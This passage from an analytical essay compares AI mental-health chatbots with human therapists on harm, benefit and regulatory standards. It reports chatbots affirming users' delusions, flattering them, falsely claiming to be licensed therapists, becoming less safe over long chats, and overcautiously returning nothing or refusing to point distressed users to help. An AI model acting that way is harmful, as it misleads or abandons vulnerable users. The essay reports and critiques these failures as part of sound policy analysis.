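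One survey classified 76% of 1,000 chatbot users as lightly to moderately dependent. This figure probably reflects the questionnaire more than the users' actual dependence, because nobody has checked such questionnaires against a clinical diagnosis. Clients can come to depend on therapists too, although few of the Germans in Strauss's survey reported it.

### How often does it happen?

Diel's team reviewed 119 papers. From the 32 that discussed risks in general, they listed 22 types of harm, including false information, flattery, loss of privacy and the sudden shutdown of a chatbot that someone relies on. For most of these, they concluded that nobody knows how often the harm occurs or how badly it affects users. Of the 29 studies on mental health support, 18 tested replies to prompts or invented cases. Those studies show what a chatbot can write, but a user might ignore it. Six of the seven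 papers on delusions were theoretical.

The largest number in the debate is OpenAI's 2025 estimate that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users, more than a million people, showed signs of severe distress such as suicidal thoughts or delusions. The estimate doesn't measure how often ChatGPT causes harm, because many of those people would have been in distress anyway, and ChatGPT may have helped some of them.

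NR Times' *AI chatbots may worsen mental illness, study warns* (2026) reports that researchers searched the health records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients and found cases in which chatbot use seemed to have made the illness worse, mostly by strengthening delusions. Such a search misses patients who didn't mention a chatbot or whose doctor didn't write it down. A panel described in the National Academy of Medicine's *AI Chatbots For Mental Health* concluded that chatbots are probably harming people but that nobody can measure how much.

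We therefore can't say whether AI helpers harm a larger share of their users than therapists do. The closest reassuring evidence comes from self-guided internet programmes, which don't seem to make people worse on average. But their lessons are fixed, so this evidence doesn't cover the risk of an AI helper affirming a user's delusion.

### Why equal rates can be unequal

Even if therapists and a chatbot harmed the same share of people on average, they could differ in how the harm is distributed.

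If 10,000 therapists have 50 clients each, and every therapist has a 1% chance of having a dangerous habit that harms one in ten of their clients, about 100 therapists will have the habit and they will harm about 500 of the 500,000 clients. That number will usually be between 400 and 600. If all 500,000 people instead use the same chatbot, which has a 1% chance of a flaw that harms one in ten users, the average is still 500. But there is a 99% chance that the chatbot doesn't have the flaw, and a 1% chance that it does and harms 50,000 people, possibly within days of an update. Crisis services that can cope with 500 extra cases might not cope with 50,000.

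A shared flaw is also harder for the user to escape. Someone with a bad therapist can find another, who will probably have different faults. Someone who opens a new chat gets the same model. In *DistressBench*, one system returned nothing at all in 34.2% of conversations with a pattern of escalation, apparently because of a safety filter, but in only 0.8% of those about planning a suicide. Agitated users would keep running into that filter however often they tried again. (Therapists can share mistakes as well, because they learn from the same teachers and textbooks, but they don't all change their practice overnight.)

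Therapists can also arrange for a client to go to hospital, and in the United States they have a duty to protect anyone whom a client credibly threatens. Moore's team notes that it isn't clear what a chatbot should do about such a threat. Staff monitored Therabot during its trial, but most chatbots don't have this kind of monitoring.

Automatic alerts, an obvious substitute, would produce many false alarms. If 0.15% of a million users are in severe distress, that is 1,500 people. A detector that caught all of them and wrongly flagged only 1% of the others would raise about 11,500 alerts, and nearly seven out of eight would be false. A company could reasonably offer a crisis line to everyone flagged, but it couldn't send the police to all of them.

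Finally, a therapy session ends after about an hour, and the client has a week to sleep, see friends and hear other opinions, while a chatbot conversation can continue all night. Models seem to get less safe as conversations get longer, so the people who use them most intensively may get the least safe responses. But constant availability also helps people who need company at three in the morning, so a strict time limit would also do some harm.

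### Advantages of software

In other ways, software is easier to make safe, because chatbots leave a record. The logs behind *DelusionEval* contain 391,562 messages, which an earlier paper, *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), analysed in detail. Hardly any therapist could produce a comparable record of what they said to a client who got worse. Most human failures happen in private, and the therapist may not notice them.

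A developer can also correct a mistake for every user at once, whereas retraining 10,000 therapists would take years. The fall from 50.3% to 15.6% between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 shows how large such improvements can be. In *DistressBench*, the best model met 74.6% of the criteria for calming a crisis and the median model only 46.0%, so most developers could probably do much better with existing technology. But the rise from 32.3% to 50.3% between GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o shows that an update can spread a problem just as fast.

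Records only help if somebody examines them, and the company that holds them may prefer not to look or not to publish what it finds. Keeping them also risks a loss of privacy, the harm mentioned most often in the general papers in Diel's review. A single leak could expose the secrets of far more people than one careless therapist could.

### How many users would a trial need?

Trials are a poor way to find rare harms. Suppose a chatbot seriously harms 1 user in 1,000. Each user then has a 0.999 chance of escaping harm, and the chance that all *n* users in a trial escape is 0.999 multiplied by itself *n* times. To rule out a rate this high with 95% confidence, a trial with no cases needs enough users to bring that chance down to 5%:

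0.999ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 3,000

As a rule of thumb, if none of the *n* users in a trial experiences a particular harm, its true rate could still be as high as 3/*n*. In the Therabot trial, 106 people received the chatbot, so even if none of them had come to serious harm, the rate could have been nearly 3%. A harm that affects 1 in 1,000 users would probably not show up in a trial of that size, but it would affect 1,000 people in an app with a million users.

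A trial of 3,000 users can rule out a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 only if no cases occur. If one case occurs, the trial needs about 4,700 users. Many of the harms that matter most, such as suicide attempts, also happen to people who don't use a chatbot, so researchers need a control group. To have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, they would need about 23,500 people in each group.

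Trials comparing harms would also need to include the people most at risk. The Therabot trial excluded anyone with active suicidal thoughts, mania or psychosis. That was a sensible precaution, but those are the users a chatbot seems most likely to harm, and a perfect safety record among everyone else would be little evidence that it is safe for them.

A popular app has enough users to test whether a new version does more harm than the old one. The company could give the new version to a random half of its users first and compare how many in each half showed signs of a crisis over the following weeks. No clinic could do the same for a new way of training therapists. But the count would miss people who were harmed and stopped using the app, so the company would also have to follow up with users who left.

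## Should the standard be typical human performance or an absolute one?

Regulators can't wait for trials with tens of thousands of users before they decide how good an AI helper has to be. Better evidence wouldn't fully settle the question, because the same chatbot can pass against one baseline and fail against another. Suppose 30% of a chatbot's depressed users respond, compared with 20% of people who get no treatment and 42% of people who see a therapist. Whether a company should be free to sell the chatbot depends on what its users would otherwise have done, and on what the company owes them regardless of how well therapists do.

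### As good as an ordinary therapist

The argument for using typical human performance as the standard is that a stricter one would harm patients. Clinics are already allowed to operate with average therapists. If a chatbot helped as many people as an average therapist does, at the same risk, a regulator who blocked it for being imperfect would leave some of those people ill.

Nicholas Jacobson of the Therabot team made a similar point in November 2025 to advisers of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. According to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), he cautioned against expecting perfection and compared AI helpers to self-driving cars, where human performance is the benchmark.

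On this view, a stricter rule for machines is a double standard. Philosophers have also debated this in relation to whether algorithms should have to explain their decisions. Zerilli and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, worry that critics hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard, possibly because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. Young (2022) describes similar research by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, who think people demand explanations from algorithms, but not from judges or doctors, because they wrongly believe they understand how humans decide.

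This work is about transparency, so it applies to therapy only by analogy, but the analogy is fairly good. Therapy happens in private, and clients seldom learn how a therapist's other clients did, so people could easily overestimate how well it works. Someone might be appalled to hear that 70% of a chatbot's users don't respond to treatment, without knowing that 58% of patients in trials of therapy for depression don't either.

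Other philosophers defend a double standard. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, argue that in two kinds of situation people should demand more transparency from algorithms than from humans. One good reason to treat machines differently in therapy is that a flaw in a popular chatbot reaches all its users at once. Another is accountability. Kabrel points out that therapists are licensed, trained and supervised, and a chatbot has no equivalent professional responsibility.

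These are good reasons to test updates carefully and make developers liable for harm, but not to demand that a chatbot cure more people than a therapist does.

How good a helper must be is a separate question from how much evidence is needed to show it. A person who passes an exam in clinical psychology almost certainly knows not to offer a client condolences on the client's own death. A language model might pass the same exam and still do this, a mistake one therapy bot has made. It is therefore reasonable to ask for more evidence from the model, even if both must meet the same standard.

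Nobody knows exactly how well humans typically perform. Therapists differ a lot, and the best figures for ordinary practice, which come from the NHS, have no control group. A regulator would therefore have to measure typical performance before using it as the standard.

### Why average may be too low

Supporters of the best-practice baseline worry that copying mediocre care would make it permanent. At present, therapists vary in quality, so a client who does badly with one can try another, and trainees can learn from the best. If a single chatbot built to match the average replaced many therapists, average care could become the best anyone gets. A company that met the standard would have less reason to spend money exceeding it. Quality could fall if each new version only had to come close to the last one.

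Developers can also improve a chatbot for all its users at once, which nobody can do with a workforce, so it seems fair to ask more of developers. Kabrel wants evidence that people keep using a chatbot outside trials and that it works within ordinary health services, because earlier digital tools often did well in trials and then failed in practice. Kabrel also points out that some people come to therapy in crisis, some are stable and want deep change, and others just want information or a few skills. A chatbot that suits people who want skills may be useless in a crisis.

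The drawback of such a demanding standard is that it delays help. Suppose a strict rule keeps the chatbot with a 30% response rate off the market for a year, and the version that finally passes achieves 32%. If its users would otherwise have had no treatment, the delay means 10 fewer responses for every 100 of them. The better version then adds two responses per 100 users each year, so it takes five years to make up the loss, and longer if the company would have improved the chatbot anyway. If the year's delay raised the response rate to 40%, one year would be enough.

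Small improvements therefore rarely justify a long delay, but large ones can. Best practice seems more useful as a target for developers and a test of bold marketing claims than as a condition for any release. Kabrel's position allows a chatbot that hasn't met the full criteria to be offered for a narrow purpose, such as managing mild depressive symptoms, as long as nobody presents it as equivalent to psychotherapy.

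### What would the user get otherwise?

A comparison with therapists is irrelevant to someone who has no therapist and no prospect of getting one. Many people could be in that position. Becker's Behavioral Health's *FDA panel reviews AI tools for mental health use* reports that nearly 58 million American adults have been diagnosed with a mental illness, and that the percentage of patients with a mental health diagnosis rose by 39.8% between 2019 and 2023.

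Those figures show how many people may need help but don't show how many go without it. The KFF poll comes closer to showing that, since it found that uninsured adults were especially likely to ask AI about mental health. Caroline Pearson, whose institute evaluates digital health tools for health plans and employers, told the FDA's advisers that the tools show the greatest benefit in people who aren't receiving other care.

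The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) describes the scenario around which the agency built its meeting, in which someone with major depression has repeatedly refused therapy but is willing to try a chatbot that a doctor prescribes. The committee felt that a waiting list might not be an ideal control group. Although this patient would otherwise get no therapy, they have a doctor and aren't waiting for anything, so usual care is the closer comparison. It would also probably make the chatbot's benefit look smaller.

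The alternative to a purpose-built therapy chatbot is now often ChatGPT. A company that shows only that its product is better than nothing hasn't shown that people who use ChatGPT for support should switch to it.

The main objection to this baseline is that the chatbot can change the alternative. Brooke Trainum, of the American Psychiatric Association, warned the committee that AI tools could divert people from proven treatments. Committee members also worried about underserved groups being given chatbots while everyone else gets human care. If insurers came to accept a cheap chatbot as treatment, they might pay for fewer therapists. More people would then have no human alternative, and the chatbot would look better because access to therapists had got worse.

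This is a serious worry, but banning chatbots wouldn't provide a psychologist to someone in a rural area who has none. Whether AI does more good than harm overall depends partly on how many people give up a therapist to use it, compared with how many give up no other support.

### How many people can leave their therapists?

The response rates at the start of this section allow a rough calculation. The 42% comes from trials of therapy for depression, but the 20% and 30% are assumptions.

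For every 100 people who use the chatbot instead of getting no treatment, 30 respond instead of 20, a gain of 10. For every 100 who use it instead of a therapist, 30 respond instead of 42, a loss of 12. If *N* people are newly helped, meaning that they would otherwise have had nothing, and *D* people leave a therapist, the total number of responses changes by

0.10*N* − 0.12*D*

Total benefit rises only while *D*/*N* is below 0.10 / 0.12, or about 83 people leaving a therapist for every 100 newly helped. If 60 leave, there are about three more responses overall, but if 100 leave, there are two fewer.

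In general, the limit is the chatbot's advantage over no treatment divided by the therapist's advantage over the chatbot. The table shows how the limit changes when one of the three rates changes by five percentage points.

| Response rate untreated | Response rate with AI | Response rate with a therapist | Most people who can leave a therapist per 100 newly helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | 42% | 83 |
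| 15% | 30% | 42% | 125 |
| 25% | 30% | 42% | 42 |
| 20% | 25% | 42% | 29 |
| 20% | 35% | 42% | 214 |
| 20% | 30% | 37% | 143 |
| 20% | 30% | 47% | 59 |

The chatbot's response rate matters most, because a lower rate both shrinks the gain for people who had nothing and increases the loss for people who had a therapist. It is also very uncertain. The average effect in the November 2026 review of generative chatbots, 0.21, would raise a response rate of 20% to only about 26%, and the limit would then be about 38. Any number of people could switch without reducing the total if the chatbot were as good as a therapist, but every switch would be a loss if it were no better than nothing.

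Nobody knows the real ratio. A limit of 83 per 100 means up to 45% of these users (83 out of 183) could be people who would otherwise have seen a therapist. The KFF poll can't show whether the true share is above or below 45%, because it doesn't show what people would have done without AI.

The calculation also assumes that when someone leaves a therapist, their place stays empty. Where therapists have long waiting lists, someone else will take it. If 100 people leave for the chatbot and 100 untreated people take their places, the people who left lose 12 responses and the new clients gain 22, a net gain of 10. In such a service, the greater danger is not clients leaving but managers responding by employing fewer therapists.

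People who quit therapy because it wasn't working for them probably lose less than the average person who quits. People with severe illness may lose more, and few trials have tested chatbots on them.

Finally, a total leaves out harms and doesn't show whether the result is fair. Someone who thinks help for people with nothing should count double would accept 167 departures for every 100 people newly helped. Others, who think it's wrong to take away existing care, might object if an insurer forced even one person to change, whatever the total.

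### What no average can excuse

Companies owe their users some things regardless of how human therapists behave. In Strauss's German survey, 5.7% of clients had felt mocked by their therapist. If 5% of a chatbot's users felt mocked by it, the developer could hardly defend it by pointing out that the rate for therapists is slightly higher.

Honesty is another example. Two researchers at the FDA meeting, William Agnew and Desmond Ong, told the committee that many chatbots falsely claim to be licensed therapists. A user who believes this claim hasn't really agreed to the treatment they are getting, even if the chatbot helps them. Requiring chatbots to tell the truth about what they are is no stricter than the rule for people, who aren't allowed to pretend to be licensed therapists either.

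The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, passed in 2025, requires therapists to get a client's written consent before using AI to help with a recorded or transcribed session. Accepting general terms of use that mention AI among unrelated matters doesn't count as consent, although people agree to most online services that way.

Lawmakers have begun to write fixed rules for chatbots that users treat as companions. Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, describes a law that prohibits a dozen "unsafe AI companion features" for users under 18. The law takes effect in January 2027, and developers who break it could be forced to shut down their chatbots. A developer could not defend a prohibited feature by showing that human friends harm teenagers just as much.

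An absolute standard is harder to defend when it covers results as well as conduct. A rule that no user may get worse would also ban human therapy, in which about 5% of depressed patients get worse. Excessive caution can also do harm, as when a chatbot won't tell a suicidal person where to find help. The FDA seems to recognise this in its August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices, which Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) summarises. Under the tests the FDA is considering, a chatbot that refuses too much would fail, and sending everyone to the emergency department would count as a harm.

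An absolute standard works best when only its rules about conduct are absolute. Developers can be required never to advertise a chatbot as a licensed therapist and always to offer a route to human help in a crisis, but they cannot promise that nobody will get worse. The only sensible way to limit how many people get worse is to base the limit on the rates seen with human therapy and with no treatment. An absolute standard therefore still depends on those baselines for its limit on harm.

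### Combining the standards

A regulator could combine the two standards by setting a fixed safety floor for every AI helper and then judging benefit against whatever the intended users would otherwise get. The comparison would depend on what the company claims for its product. A chatbot for people without a therapist would have to do better than usual care. One sold as a replacement for therapists would have to show in a non-inferiority trial that it was about as good as they are.

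The FDA's advisers leaned towards a similar approach. They were more comfortable with a chatbot for mild symptoms than for moderate or severe depression. They would consider over-the-counter sales to people with a diagnosis only for mild cases, and only if the evidence was as strong as for supervised use. They also discussed requiring trials to show that a chatbot working without a clinician does as well as one with human involvement. This comparison is a useful addition to the four baselines, because the best alternative to an AI working alone may be the same AI with a person checking on it.

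A mixed standard is weak because a product's label doesn't determine who uses it. Diana Zuckerman, who heads a health research centre, told the committee that the distinction between wellness tools and treatment is flawed, because a vulnerable user can move quickly from a mild problem to a crisis. If she is right, even an app for everyday stress needs to meet a minimum safety standard designed for suicidal users. Jacobson, however, warned against rigid rules that tie a chatbot to one diagnosis or make it available only on prescription. Many patients have several disorders, and many people already use general models that aren't regulated as treatment.

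Both points seem right. They suggest a strict safety floor for everyone and fairly flexible rules about who may use the product. But the comparison used to judge benefit shouldn't be too flexible. If a company could compare its chatbot with a waiting list whenever it liked, almost any chatbot that people enjoyed using might pass.

### Who has to prove it?

Most chatbots still lack this evidence, so someone also has to decide what happens in the meantime. Michael Abrams, of the consumer group Public Citizen, argued at the FDA meeting that standalone AI tools for serious disorders should go through rigorous evaluation first. He said the FDA too often approves products and looks for problems later. He also feared that companies would use the FDA's approval as a defense when users tried to hold them responsible for harm.

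Industry speakers were more worried about delay. Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI, which makes the chatbot Ash, argued that generative wellness products can be low risk under existing guidance and shouldn't face overly prescriptive new rules. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, warns in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that a framework badly calibrated "in either direction" could keep useful tools from patients.

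Companies should probably have to produce most of the evidence, because they hold the conversation logs, decide when to change the model and make the claims. Deciding when they should have to produce it is harder. According to Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026), the FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices through FDA review, strongly supports this trade. It argues that trials before release can bankrupt a company and test a single frozen version, while monitoring catches failures nobody could have predicted.

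That argument is sound for rare harms, which only show up among thousands of users, but not for benefit. Measuring benefit requires a control group, which is much easier to set up before everybody has access. It would be reasonable to require a controlled trial of benefit before release and to look for rare harms afterwards.

Monitoring also protects people only if someone acts on the results, and Zuckerman doubted that an understaffed agency could keep up with products that change constantly. The FDA may not accept monitoring after release in place of earlier evidence anyway. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) notes that existing FDA guidance already allows data collected after release to fill some gaps, but that the agency has been reluctant to rely on it.

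People who want to ban AI therapy also need to show that users would be better off with what they would do instead. A ban might help if most users would see a therapist, but it might do harm if most would open a general chatbot with no clinical testing.

### What regulators use now

Regulators don't hold human therapists to any of the four baselines as researchers use them. A therapist gets a licence by completing training and passing exams, and doesn't have to show that clients recover. If a client complains, the usual test is the *standard of care*, roughly what a competent professional would have done in the same situation. This is close to the typical human baseline, but it concerns the therapist's conduct, so a therapist can meet it even if the client never improves.

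Credentials predict outcomes poorly, so licensing does little to guarantee that clients benefit. It does ensure that clients can complain about a practitioner and that a licensing board can stop that person from practising.

Patricia Arean, a former division director at the US National Institute of Mental Health, suggested to the FDA's advisers that chatbots could go through something similar. Assessors would evaluate the development team, review transcripts or simulated sessions, and keep checking the chatbot after release. The FDA's discussion paper from August 2026 takes up this idea for medical AI in general. A device would first take the equivalent of a board exam on areas such as clinical knowledge and safety. It would then be tested in conditions closer to real use, which could mean using old patient records, holding conversations with trained actors, or running a full clinical trial.

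The FDA also discusses what to compare a device with. One option, quoted in DHInsights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026), is a panel of qualified clinicians whose consensus reflects the standard of care. Another is "a median clinician in practice", which is almost by definition the typical human baseline. A panel can correct its members' individual mistakes, so its consensus will probably be better than most clinicians' answers, and so nearer to best practice.

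Both standards judge a therapy chatbot by its performance on a task, which is a weakness because ratings of therapists' skill hardly predict whether their clients get better. A chatbot could match the median therapist in a simulated session and still help fewer people. A therapy chatbot therefore seems to need a prospective clinical study, although the FDA, according to Innolitics, says that a device might not need one in every case.

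None of this is policy yet, and the FDA's page for *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* says the paper is for discussion only. The law firm Covington, in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), warns that formal policy may be months or years away and sees no sign that the FDA wants a separate standard of evidence for generative AI. The agency has since received more than 500 comments on the paper, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Moen's *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?* (2026) reports that the FDA had authorised 1,614 AI-enabled devices by September 2026, none of them a generative product for a mental health condition.

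American states have moved faster, mostly by extending the licensing rules for humans. The Illinois law bars anyone from offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for tasks such as scheduling and notes, but may not let it communicate therapeutically with clients or detect their emotions. Each violation can bring a penalty of up to $10,000. The law exempts religious counselling, peer support and self-help materials that don't claim to be therapy.

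Several states followed in 2026, with laws that rest largely on states' power to license mental health professionals (Becker's Behavioral Health, *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026*, 2026). *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont alongside Illinois and Nevada, but "ban" is too strong for some of these laws. Tennessee's law stops companies from presenting an AI as a qualified mental health professional (Sutton, *Tennessee joins states regulating use of AI in mental health*), so a chatbot that made no such claim could presumably comply.

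Other states regulate conduct without reserving therapy for humans. Nebraska requires chatbots to disclose that they are AI, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. Utah gives companies a legal defence if they meet a long list of conditions, including involving a licensed therapist in development and putting users' health ahead of engagement and profit (Manatt, *AI Use in Mental Health*, 2025). State laws on companion chatbots come closest to a fixed safety floor. Moen's *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots* (2026) counts eleven states where these laws require referrals in a crisis and disclosure that the user is talking to an AI.

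California considered a middle course, a bill that would have required a licensed professional to validate AI-generated advice (So, *California pitches bill to block use of artificial intelligence chatbots*, 2026). The governor vetoed it, according to The Professions Cloud's *California Vetoed Its AI Therapy Bill (SB 903)* (2026).

The Illinois law sets no performance standard. A company couldn't offer a chatbot as therapy in Illinois even if the chatbot outperformed every therapist in the state, while an untrained volunteer can give peer support. Supporters of the typical human baseline could fairly call that a double standard. The law's defenders can answer that peer supporters don't claim to provide therapy and don't each talk to a million people. But general chatbots do talk to millions, and it is much less clear how far the law applies to one that never claims to offer therapy. Someone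 in Illinois who can't find a therapist may therefore be unable to get a chatbot that researchers have tested for depression, and instead use one they haven't tested.
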